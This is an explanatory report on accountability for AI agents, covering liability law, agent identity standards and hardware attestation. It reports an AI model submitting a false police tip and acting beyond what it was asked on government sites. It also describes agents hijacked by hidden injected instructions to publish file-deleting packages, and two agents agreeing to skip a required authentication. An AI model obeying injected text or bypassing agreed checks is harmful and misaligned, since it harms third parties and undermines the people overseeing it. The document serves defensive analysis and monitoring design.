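It is reasonable to make hardware attestation optional for actions that affect somebody else's system. A package registry, for example, can establish from its own log what it received and which credential came with it, without trusting the operator's computer. But the log can't show which model produced the request or what the agent did to files on the operator's machine. The only evidence of those may come from the operator's software, so an attestation quote is more useful there.

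The design depends on record keepers that are independent of each other. The draft requires an auditing service that is logically distinct from the user, agent or tool it records. But it also allows one organisation to fill several roles, and lets agents keep their own audit stores and exchange records directly. Kühlewind and Birkholz concede that the second arrangement requires more trust in the agent's operator.

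### Transparency logs

An operator who keeps records privately can rewrite them before anyone asks to see them. A transparency log is a list, ideally run by someone else, that accepts new entries and makes it detectable if anyone alters or removes old ones. The operator submits a signed record and gets back a receipt that fixes the record's place in the list.

Most transparency logs use a hash tree. The log hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root. A receipt for an entry contains the neighbouring hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry, about 20 for a log of a million entries. The operator can also prove that each new root extends the previous one, so anyone who kept an earlier root can detect a change to an old entry.

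A dishonest log operator might still show different lists to different people. Under the draft, deployments that need protection against this would register their records with several logs and check that the logs agree. The draft relies on SCITT, a transparency architecture that the IETF is developing, for the format of records and receipts.

A receipt proves that a record existed in a certain form when the operator registered it, but the operator can still register a false entry. Attestation helps with this problem by providing evidence about the software that wrote the entry. Under the draft, operators would register important records before the records leave their systems, or as soon as the network permits. Before registering a record, the operator can change it or decide not to register it. An omission may still be discovered if a service has a record of a request that is missing from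 the agent's log.

Prompts often contain personal or confidential information, which limits how much an operator should put into such a log. The operator can register only a hash and keep the text elsewhere, but then somebody has to preserve the text, since nobody can reconstruct it from the hash. Even the hash reveals when an interaction took place. The shared task identifier also lets services follow a user's activity from one service to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting the identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it, or using a different one for each service where nobody needs to link the records.

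They also list three problems that the architecture doesn't solve. A hostile service may refuse to record what happened, the operators in every role may collude, and the model behind the agent may be misaligned. The first two would be serious obstacles in a dispute, because the parties with the most relevant records may also have the most to lose from them.

### The proposal at the IETF

The architecture has no official standing at the IETF. Kühlewind (2026) asked in May for a "birds of a feather" session, where participants discuss whether to take up a new area of work. The request, titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, went through two revisions within a week. The IETF declined it on 6 July 2026.

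The September draft is therefore still a proposal by two individuals, and it will expire on 11 March 2027 unless they replace it. It lists standards that still have to be written, including formats for each kind of record and a way to pass the audit context between services, and the field names in its examples are placeholders. An auditor cannot yet expect to be able to combine an airline's records with a booking agency's.

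### What NIST has asked for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has approached the subject through companies' existing login and access systems. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) outlined a possible NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for comments. Several of their questions are central to accountability: how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and verifiable, how to tie an agent's actions back to a human authorisation, and whether agent identities should be "tied to specific hardware, software, or organizational boundaries".

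NIST had thus left the question of hardware open in February. Most of the standards that Booth and colleagues proposed to try, such as OAuth, were for granting access and managing accounts. Their list included SPIRE, which can attest the identity of a running program, but not the TPM specifications or RFC 9334.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk announcement (Galluzzo, 2026). SpruceID, a digital identity company, answered yes to the paper's question about hardware. It wants each agent to have a lasting identity tied to its hardware, software and ownership, with a delegation chain back to a "responsible legal person". Permissions would be temporary and specific to a task. That position is close to Ganesan's, although a legal person can be a company. In a reply to a separate NIST request about agent security,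 the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warned that people expect finer-grained results from identity systems than those systems can yet deliver.

NIST published a first reaction to the comments in August, in a blog post by Fisher and Galluzzo. *Back to the Future* argues that agents need their own identifiers and credentials, bound to the user or system that operates them. Giving an agent one's own password, or running it under one's own account on a local computer, leads to the missing attribution that Ganesan describes and weakens non-repudiation, meaning evidence strong enough that a person can't credibly deny an action.

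The post mentions hardware roots of trust once, as something many people expect cloud deployments to use. For local agents, it recommends restricting what the agent can reach, for example by running it in a sandbox. These restrictions would reduce the harm an agent can do, but they wouldn't prove to an outsider what software the agent was running.

NIST shares Ganesan's concern that people may stop reading approval requests. Attackers sometimes send a victim so many login prompts that the victim eventually accepts one. An agent that keeps asking for permission can similarly train its user to click "allow". Attestation can't fix this, because the weakness is in the approval itself.

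On 27 October, Booth (2026) and three colleagues published the promised sequel to the August post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, which covers the principles that a durable design needs.

NIST's planned project would begin with agents inside companies and other large organisations, where an employer already knows its staff and can require them to use particular machines and accounts. The February paper leaves outside agents from untrusted sources to possible later work. The matplotlib agent was one of these, and nobody could name its operator.

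## The case that the law already finds a responsible party

In many disputes, unlike the matplotlib case, both sides know from the start who ran the software. A passenger who gets wrong information from an airline's chatbot knows which airline it was, and a shop that receives an order from a customer's agent has a payment and a delivery address. On the view that existing law is enough, liability depends on who made, sold, used or profited from the software, so a chip's signature matters little when nobody disputes whose agent it was.

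### Contracts made by software

US states settled whether a program can commit its user to a contract long before language models existed. *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, says the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999, applies in every state except New York. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person's review.

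Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract with each other. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* applies this rule "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the programs did. A program can also form a contract with a person who has reason to know that their clicks will make the program complete the deal. The Maine Legislature left the terms of these contracts to the ordinary law that governs them. A user whose shopping agent orders the wrong coat therefore can't escape the contract merely because they never saw the order, though they may have other arguments, such as mistake.

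Under section 9 of UETA, an electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. Anyone may prove this "in any manner", including by showing how well a security procedure works. A person's acts include those of their electronic agent, according to the official comments. UETA creates no presumption that a signature is genuine, and a signature's effect depends on the circumstances and any agreement between the parties.

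Hardware evidence is easy to use under this rule. A seller could use a signature from Ganesan's authenticator, along with its attestation, to argue that an order came from the buyer's agent and not from a thief with a copied token. But the seller could also rely on the buyer's payment card, past orders and emails, which would be enough in most consumer disputes.

UETA covers only transactions between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, so it does not help a stranger whose files an agent deletes. Its drafters also had in mind programs that follow preset instructions. In their comments, they anticipated programs that act autonomously and left it to the courts to adapt the rules.

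The word "agent" also suggests agency law, under which a human agent can bind a principal by acting with the principal's authority. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that US courts often consult, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it rather than as an agent. If the program malfunctions, even in a way that neither its designer nor its user foresaw, the legal consequences for the user are the same as if any other tool had malfunctioned.

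Whether the law treats software as a tool or more like an employee affects how much a mandate protects the person who signs it. An employer can sometimes avoid a contract by showing that an employee had no authority to make it and that the other side should have known. If software is only a tool, a private limit on what it may do probably won't protect the user against an outsider who never saw the limit. In Ganesan's design, the service receives the mandate and checks each request against it, so a service that accepted a forbidden order would have trouble claiming that it relied on the agent in good faith.

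### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its chatbot is a small claim from British Columbia. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that passengers could apply for them within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the week. Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel.

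In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Civil Resolution Tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated Moffatt's claim as one of negligent misrepresentation and ruled in Moffatt's favour. Moffatt had to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was misleading and negligent, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Rivers found that Moffatt had proved all of these and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

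Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this a "remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It made no difference whether a customer got the information from the chatbot or an ordinary page.

The tribunal reached this result with very little technical evidence. Moffatt had a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee had admitted by email that the chatbot used "misleading words". Rivers decided the case without any information from the airline about the nature of the chatbot. An attestation quote naming the exact model would not have changed the result, because nobody disputed whose chatbot it was or what it had written.

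Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but did not supply the relevant part, so its contractual defence failed. It also offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers inferred that such evidence would not have helped the airline and accepted the figure of about $380 each way that Moffatt had heard on the phone. An operator who withholds a damaging attestation quote could face the same inference, even though Sokolov's scheme has no verdict for a missing quote.

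The case is a modest precedent because the tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a commentary by the Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. The chatbot was also serving a customer on its owner's website, whereas an agent that publishes a package or posts on a stranger's site leaves much weaker evidence of who operates it.

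### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the company that trained a model, a firm that adapted it and the person who ran it. The state enacted it as AB 316 in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for senators, acknowledges that no defendant was known to have won with this defence, so the bill was a precaution. The analysis gives *Moffatt* as an example of an attempt, quoting a BBC article in which the airline calls the chatbot a "separate legal entity". But in the decision, that phrase is Rivers's description of what the airline's unexplained argument amounted to. So even the leading example is weak evidence that companies were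 trying to blame their software.

TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They worried that courts would read it as barring any evidence about an AI system, including evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it and who else was at fault. Senators amended the bill in September 2025, and the final text expressly lets defendants present such evidence.

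The claimant still has to prove a case. California already makes people liable for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care in managing their property, and AB 316 only removes one defense. If a developer's agent publishes the package that deletes its users' files, the developer can't argue that the agent did it on its own, but can still argue that no reasonable person would have foreseen it or that the model's maker was mostly to blame.

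Evidence about the software is more useful when defendants blame each other. If the model's maker says the developer had switched off a safeguard or swapped in another model, the court has to find out which software was running. An attestation quote that covers the runtime and the model could help establish that, while Moffatt's screenshot could not.

### The EU's new product liability rules

In the European Union, an injured person will often be able to claim compensation from the maker of faulty software without proving negligence. The revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which replaces rules from 1985, counts software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

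The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. Liability falls first on the manufacturer and on anyone who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control. The maker of a faulty component can also be liable. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can claim against the product's importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative or, if there is neither, the company that stored and shipped the product.

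A distributor can also become liable if it doesn't name one of these parties, or its own supplier, within a month of a request. The same can apply to an online marketplace that appears to consumers to be the seller. These rules address the problem of the missing defendant without new technology, because a seller who wants to avoid paying must record who supplied the goods.

Agent makers usually hold the relevant logs, but under the directive a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. This power is subject to limits that protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understandable form, which would matter for a list of TPM register values, for example. Several presumptions also help the claimant.

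| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| The product was defective | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence, or the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or it obviously malfunctioned in normal use |
| The defect caused the damage | The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect |
| Defect, causation or both | Technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that the defect or the causal link is likely |

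The defendant can rebut any of these. Attestation might therefore be more useful to manufacturers than to the people they injure. A company accused of selling a defective agent could use an attestation quote from the customer's machine to show that the customer had altered the runtime.

The directive leaves out many harms that agents cause. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of data. The directive does not cover property used exclusively for work, or data used for professional purposes. In the package example, a user who lost family photographs might have a claim, but a business that lost its customer database would not. The directive also excludes damage to a person's reputation and purely financial losses, such as the unwanted business-class ticket in Kühlewind and Birkholz's example.

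It also applies to makers and suppliers of products, so claims against someone who merely uses an agent carelessly fall under national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such fault-based claims easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

### Developer or user: the proposals in Congress

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). But legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the federal government to hold anyone accountable for harm an agent causes. There are also few precedents on whether the developer or the user pays, and the conduct of both affects what a model does.

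Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, is more confident about civil claims. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, he testified that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both provide a basis for accountability. Criminal law is harder to apply, because hacking offences may require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote for human offenders. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), Ohm also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable, which means liable without proof of fault.

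Members of Congress have since put forward three proposals on the subject, none of which is law.

- **The Hawley–Murphy bill.** Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would make both developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. When Hawley announced the plan, the division was that AI firms would answer for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.
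- **The CLAIM Act.** Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act on 7 October, in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.
- **The SAFE AI Act.** Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, one Republican and two Democrats, announced an outline in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Targeted News Service carried their release of the draft text on 2 December.

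The SAFE AI Act is mainly about safety standards for the most capable models. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). A stranger harmed by an agent could then claim from the model's developer, often a large and easily identified company, without first finding the operator. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

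If the developer is liable, the claimant has less need to identify the user but needs other evidence. The claimant would have to show which company's model the agent used, which is difficult if the operator is unknown and switches between models. The developer might reply that the agent did exactly what the user asked. A signed mandate and an action record would help settle that. Hawley's division between reckless design and reckless deployment would raise similar factual disputes.

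### A false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic (2026), in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, disclosed on 9 October that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by government agencies. One of these actions took place in July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The tip ended up marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to reports that month in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times's *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...*

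Once the incident came to light, the responsible party was easy to identify because Anthropic had made the model, was running it, and reported the tip itself. There was no separate customer or supplier to share the blame. The problem since July had been the lack of prompt detection and disclosure.

Anthropic could have supplied both without special hardware by monitoring the model better. A log of the model's web requests would have contained the tip, though a person or program would have had to check it. On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, the Trump administration's new AI task force demanded much the same of all developers. In a statement that Eastland quotes, it said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" or face unspecified consequences.

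A credential tied to the operator might still have shortened the delay. If the tip had arrived with a signature naming Anthropic, the police could have called the company in July. But the police site would have needed a way to check signatures, and the model would have had to use its credential instead of just filling in the form. A site that accepts anonymous tips can't easily require a credential.

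The delay could have mattered a great deal if detectives had believed the tip and questioned an innocent person. Until October, that person could not have learned that a language model had written the accusation. They would have had a right to sue Anthropic throughout, but could not have used it without knowing that Anthropic was involved.

Criminal liability would also have been hard to establish in this case. Offences of false reporting generally require that the person knew the report was false, and it is not clear that anyone at Anthropic knew a report existed. This is Ohm's problem of intent, and naming a person on the credential would not have solved it.

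### Companies and individuals

In most of these examples the responsible party is a company. Moffatt did not need to know which employee had set up the chatbot. The EU directive imposes liability mainly on businesses. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who authored AB 316, wanted to ensure that "there is a legal entity" to hold to account. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) presents the law as a way to promote responsible use. If an employee's agent causes harm in the course of the employee's work, the employer normally has to pay.

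*The Human Root of Trust* requires a human being behind every agent, so a company's liability alone would not satisfy it. But for someone seeking compensation, a company is usually the better defendant, since it is more likely to have money or insurance. The individual matters more for criminal charges, professional discipline and an employer's inquiry into who approved what.

Suing the company works less well if it has no assets. Someone could set up a company with an empty bank account to run a single agent, and its owner would not normally be liable for its debts. Knowing the owner's name would help the claimant only if the law made the owner personally liable.

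### Operators nobody can find

Supporters of hardware identity can fairly reply that all these rules depend on the claimant being able to find the defendant. A person who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone may copy) on their own computer has no account with a model provider, so there is no company that might have payment records, prompt logs and a reason to cooperate with a court. If that person also uses false account details elsewhere, there may be no way to identify them.

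In the United States, a claimant can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to order a website or internet provider to reveal who held an account. If the claim concerns something the defendant wrote, many courts first require evidence that the claim has merit, to protect anonymous speech. Even if the court grants the order, the records may not identify the person. A code host that never verified a user's name may have only an email address and some network addresses to hand over, and these may lead to a server rented under a false name.

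The other parties the claimant could sue are often well protected. US law largely shields websites from liability for what their users post. AB 316 leaves open arguments about causation and foreseeability, so a developer that published the weights could argue that it had no control over what a stranger did with them. The EU directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer project would probably escape liability on that ground, but a company that gives away a model to promote its paid services might not.

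The EU directive allows but does not require member states to set up compensation schemes for victims who can't recover damages from anyone. Its rule for distributors could be extended to agents more directly, by requiring a hosting company either to name the customer who ran a harmful agent or to pay for the damage itself. The company would then have good reason to check its customers' identities. The rule would still not cover an agent running on the operator's home computer.

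## What a quote proves about the agent's software and model

The three views disagree on how much a quote can help hold someone accountable. How far each is right depends on what the hardware signs.

### The fields of a TPM quote

A TPM quote is a short data structure with a signature. *TPM2 Quote*, a reference page for developers, lists these fields.

| Field | Contents | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
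| Magic value and type | Codes that mark the structure as a quote generated by a TPM | The TPM wrote the statement itself and did not just sign text that someone gave it |
| Signer | The name of the attestation key | Which key to check against the certificates |
| Extra data | A value from the caller, usually including a nonce | The TPM signed after it received this value |
| Clock information | A timer and counts of resets and restarts | Whether the machine restarted between two quotes |
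| Firmware version | The version of the TPM's own firmware | Whether the TPM has known flaws |
| Register selection | A list of registers | Which measurements the signature covers |
| Register digest | One hash of all the selected registers | What those registers held at the time of signing |

None of these fields identifies a person, a prompt or the program that requested the quote.

The verifier has to check which registers a quote covers, because a valid quote can cover only the machine's firmware. *RFC 9683*, an IETF guide to attesting routers and similar equipment, describes the usual allocation. Registers 0 to 3 are for firmware and drivers, 4 and 5 for the bootloader, 8 and 9 for what the bootloader measures, and 10 for what the operating system measures. An agent's runtime starts after the operating system, so on a Linux machine its measurement would normally be in register 10, if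 it is measured at all.

### How a register records software

To add a measurement to a register, software sends the TPM a hash. As Osborn and Challener (2013) explain, the TPM then calculates the register's new value:

new value = hash(old value ‖ measurement)

The symbol ‖ means that the TPM joins the two strings end to end before hashing them.

A toy version with two-digit numbers shows the effect. Let the "hash" be the remainder after division by 97, and let the register start at 00. The approved bootloader's measurement is 12 and the approved kernel's is 34.

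| What loads | Register after the first step | Register after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Approved bootloader (12), then approved kernel (34) | 0012 gives 12 | 1234 gives 70 |
| The same two in reverse order | 0034 gives 34 | 3412 gives 17 |
| Approved bootloader (12), then altered kernel (35) | 0012 gives 12 | 1235 gives 71 |

A verifier that expects 70 would reject the other two. The altered kernel changes the result because its measurement differs, and the reverse order changes it because each step starts from the previous result. Order can matter for security. For example, a monitor that starts after the agent may miss the agent's first actions.

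In the toy version, malicious software could easily find an extra measurement that brings the register back to 70. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256, so a program that has tampered with the boot process can't remove the evidence from the register. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0 because the older TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1, and researchers have found different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

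One register can combine thousands of measurements, and the verifier can't recover them from its final value. The machine therefore keeps an event log of every measurement and sends the log with the quote. The log isn't signed, but the verifier can apply the rule to the log's entries and check that the result matches the signed registers. It then compares each entry with its reference values.

The log is especially useful for agents. Operating systems often start programs in a different order each time they boot, so register 10 may have no single correct value. The verifier instead has to recognise every program in the log.

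The TPM can't check the first measurement. If someone has subverted the code that takes it, the verifier can't trust the later entries either.

### The matching registers in Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

Intel TDX has similar registers for confidential virtual machines. One, called MRTD, holds the measurement of the machine's initial contents. Four runtime registers, RTMR0 to RTMR3, follow the same rule as the TPM's and can record software that loads later. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) matches them to TPM registers and to AMD's equivalent.

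| Software covered | TPM registers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 0 | MRTD | Launch digest |
| Firmware data and settings | 1 and 7 | RTMR0 | None |
| Operating system kernel and boot settings | 2 to 5 | RTMR1 | None |
| Applications | 8 to 15 | RTMR2 | None |
| Reserved | None | RTMR3 | None |

AMD's hardware calculates the launch digest once, when the virtual machine starts, and has no registers to record anything that loads afterwards. An operator can work around this by including the agent's runtime in the starting image. The operator can also run a virtual TPM inside the protected machine, where the launch digest can cover the virtual TPM's code. The verifier then has to trust that code as well as the chip.

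A TDX quote also has fields for settings. *EAT profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) attestation result* (Kostal, Dittakavi and colleagues, 2024) defines a flag for debug mode, in which the host can read the virtual machine's private memory. All the measurements can be correct while debug mode is on, so a verifier that ignores the flag might trust a machine that has no protection from its host.

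The MROWNER field holds an identifier for the virtual machine's owner, but software defines this identifier, and the hardware doesn't check whom it refers to. Kostal and colleagues reproduce two sample results, one from Intel's verification service and one from Microsoft's. In both, the owner field and all four runtime registers contain only zeros, so the registers recorded no software after launch. Both results still describe the platform as up to date. They are only illustrations, but they show that a quote can pass verification without containing any information about an agent's runtime.

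Intel's verification library compares the security version numbers in the quote with current patch levels. It can report that the platform is up to date, that it is out of date, that its configuration may expose it to an attack, or that the virtual machine's own software needs extra protections. It may also advise a relaunch if the virtual machine started before the latest update and so ran on older components for a time. Intel's strict policy accepts only "up to date", and a relying party that accepts any other result has to judge the risk itself.

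### Data that the caller supplies

TDX has an equivalent of the TPM field that Sokolov used to bind an outcome to a quote. The TDX field holds 64 bytes, enough for two SHA-256 hashes, and the caller can fill it with a nonce, a public key or the hash of a longer document.

The hardware doesn't check whether these bytes are true, but an enclave's measurement can identify the program that supplied them. If that program's code is public and always fills the field with a hash of its latest output, a matching hash shows that the program produced that output.

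### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use the field in this way. A guardrail is software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or replies and blocks those that break a rule. A person who chats with somebody else's agent on Telegram has only the developer's word that a guardrail is running. The developer may be willing to prove it, but not to publish the agent's prompts. The design lets the developer prove one without publishing the other:

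1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper program and loads the wrapper into an enclave, which measures it.
2. The wrapper loads the developer's private agent, which the enclave does not measure.
3. When a user sends a message, the wrapper runs the agent under the guardrail's supervision and obtains a reply.
4. The wrapper hashes the message and the reply together and requests a quote with this hash in the caller's field.
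5. The user calculates the expected measurement from the wrapper's public code, compares it with the one in the quote, and checks the signature and the hash.

Jin and colleagues tested the design with an OpenClaw agent in an AWS Nitro Enclave, where the verifier relies on Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the attestation key. They altered the guardrail's code in ten trials, a byte of the quote in 100 trials, and the agent's reply in another 100. Verification correctly failed in all 210 trials.

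The enclave increased latency by 34% on average, with individual measurements ranging from 25% to 38%. In one test, the agent took 2.8 seconds to generate a reply instead of 2.1. Producing a quote took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds. The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times as much as a small server that could run the agent without an enclave, mainly because the enclave has to keep the guardrail's entire software environment in memory.

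Those drawbacks may be acceptable for a chatbot, but Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising the result as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and the one they used to detect harmful content, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe examples in their test. A dishonest developer can also study the open-source guardrail and find ways to get harmful replies past it. If the wrapper has a flaw that lets the unmeasured agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent could bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest the wrapper accept only prompts from the developer, not executable code.

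In the experiment, the agent's model, GPT-5.1, ran on an outside service, and so did Llama Guard. The quote could therefore prove that the wrapper contained the code to request Llama Guard's verdict and act on it, but not that the service had used Llama Guard's weights to produce that verdict.

### Measuring the model

To prove which weights an agent used, the agent's machine has to hash the weights file when loading it and extend the result into a register. Sokolov points out that Linux already has a suitable tool, the Integrity Measurement Architecture. The verifier also needs evidence about the program that loads the model, since that program could hash one file and run another.

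Someone also has to publish the expected hash. Developers often describe a model's training and test results in a document called a model card, but Otsuka and colleagues note that the card doesn't cryptographically guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes. For a secret model, the maker or an auditor would have to confirm which hash belongs to the version it tested.

If the hashes don't match, the verifier can't tell whether the operator compressed the weights, trained the model a little further or installed a different model.

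If an agent uses a hosted model instead, its operator can set up the runtime to accept only the provider's own certificate, a technique called certificate pinning. A quote that covers that runtime is evidence that the agent's requests go to the genuine service. But the user still has to trust the provider about which model answered, unless the provider also attests its own servers.

### Prompts, memory and later changes

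Two agents with the same runtime and weights can behave very differently. Otsuka and colleagues count the system prompt, the tools and the credentials as part of an agent's identity, and all of these can change while the model stays the same.

An operator could measure whatever is fixed at the start. *Who Governs the Machine?* suggests, as a speculative idea, that one quote could cover all of an agent's tools if they stay fixed for the whole session. It also notes that safe tools can be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent could use a tool that reads files and a tool that sends email to leak a customer database.

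Web pages, emails, and new memories and instructions arrive after the initial measurement. The runtime could hash each one and extend a register with the hash. If someone kept the text, this would help to show later what the agent had read. But a verifier has no reference value for an arbitrary web page, so it couldn't tell from the hash whether the page was safe.

Programs can also change in memory after they load, for example when an attacker exploits a bug. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous attestation of running programs out of their guide because it is a much larger problem that researchers are still working on.

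### Why a misled agent still produces a perfect quote

Suppose a coding agent runs in a confidential virtual machine that measures both its runtime and its weights. The agent reads an issue in a public repository, where an attacker has hidden an instruction to publish a package that deletes files. The runtime passes this text to the model, the model outputs a request to publish the package, and the runtime publishes it. The software has run as its developers built it and its measurements haven't changed, so a fresh quote passes every check.

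Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, call an agent that follows an attacker's instructions a "hijacked authorized agent". They study supercomputing centres, where many users share storage. An attacker could hide instructions in the header of an astronomy image or leave them in a shared temporary folder. The agent that reads them has its user's valid credentials, so checks on identity and permissions don't stop it. The centre also has to allow the agent's encrypted connection to the model provider, and the agent can send data out through that connection.

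Li and colleagues propose a system, AEGIS, that checks what the agent does by comparing its requests to the operating system with a list of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. If the agent breaks a rule, AEGIS can slow, suspend or end its job. AEGIS detected all four types of attack that Li and colleagues implemented. In one test, the rules alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%.

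AEGIS's "behavioral attestation" doesn't provide the same kind of evidence as a hardware quote. It depends on monitoring software that the supercomputing centre controls, so its reports would help the centre supervise its users' agents but would be less convincing to an outsider who suspected the centre. The rules also can't catch a hijacked agent that does harm within its permissions, which for the coding agent in the example might include publishing packages.

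The difficulty is that a language model's behaviour isn't fixed in advance. *Who Governs the Machine?* argues that attesting a program's code amounts to attesting its behaviour if the code is fixed and its execution is fully determined. For an agent, the paper calls the gap between attesting the code and attesting the behaviour an open problem.

It also describes an experiment by other researchers in which two agents agreed to skip part of a mutual authentication that their policy required. The researchers concluded that the language models had treated the policy as negotiable. A relying party that wants every quote checked should therefore use ordinary code that its agent cannot override.

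### GPU attestation

Large models usually run on a GPU, a separate processor that the main processor's quote doesn't describe. Even if the virtual machine is well protected, a hostile host might be able to read data on its way to an ordinary GPU. Newer GPUs can attest to their own state and set up an encrypted channel that ends inside the confidential virtual machine. According to the Trusted Computing Group, this means the user doesn't have to trust the host's operating system with this traffic.

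The user still needs evidence that the two processors belong together. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents a system called Omega that links their reports through the caller's field:

1. The user sends a nonce.
2. Omega, which has already attested the GPU and set up a secure channel to it, creates a key pair for communicating with the user.
3. Omega requests a report on the virtual machine and includes the nonce, a hash of the GPU's report and a hash of its new public key.
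4. The user checks both reports, then uses the public key to agree on a shared secret that encrypts later requests.

If someone substitutes another GPU's report, its hash no longer matches. Including the public key shows the user that the encrypted connection ends at the attested virtual machine. Omega doesn't repeat this procedure for later requests, so the evidence gets older as the session continues.

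The GPU's report identifies the GPU, not the model. To learn which weights the GPU received, the user still needs the virtual machine's measurement of the weights file.

### Proving which model produced an output

Researchers have also tried to develop verifiable inference, which means proving which model produced a particular output. One approach uses measured software in an enclave to record the model, the input and the output together. Jin and colleagues describe "attestable audits", in which the enclave provides evidence that the model a user is talking to has passed a particular audit, which would give the user a reason to care about the model's hash.

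To use a zero-knowledge proof, the provider first commits to a set of weights, for example by publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of them. For each output, it then constructs a mathematical proof that those weights and the given input lead to that output. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting a chip maker. However, generating the proof takes far more computation than running the model, and Jin and colleagues describe this overhead as prohibitive.

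Sokolov sees zero-knowledge proofs and attestation as compatible, since the first concerns the computation and the second the platform. Neither shows that the output was sensible or that anyone had authorised the agent to act on it.

### Why a third party can't re-derive an output

An auditor usually can't check an agent's output by giving the same model the same prompt and seeing whether the output matches, because the output is partly random. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the runtime normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "publish" has a probability of 60% and "wait" has 40%, two runs without tampering can lead to opposite actions.

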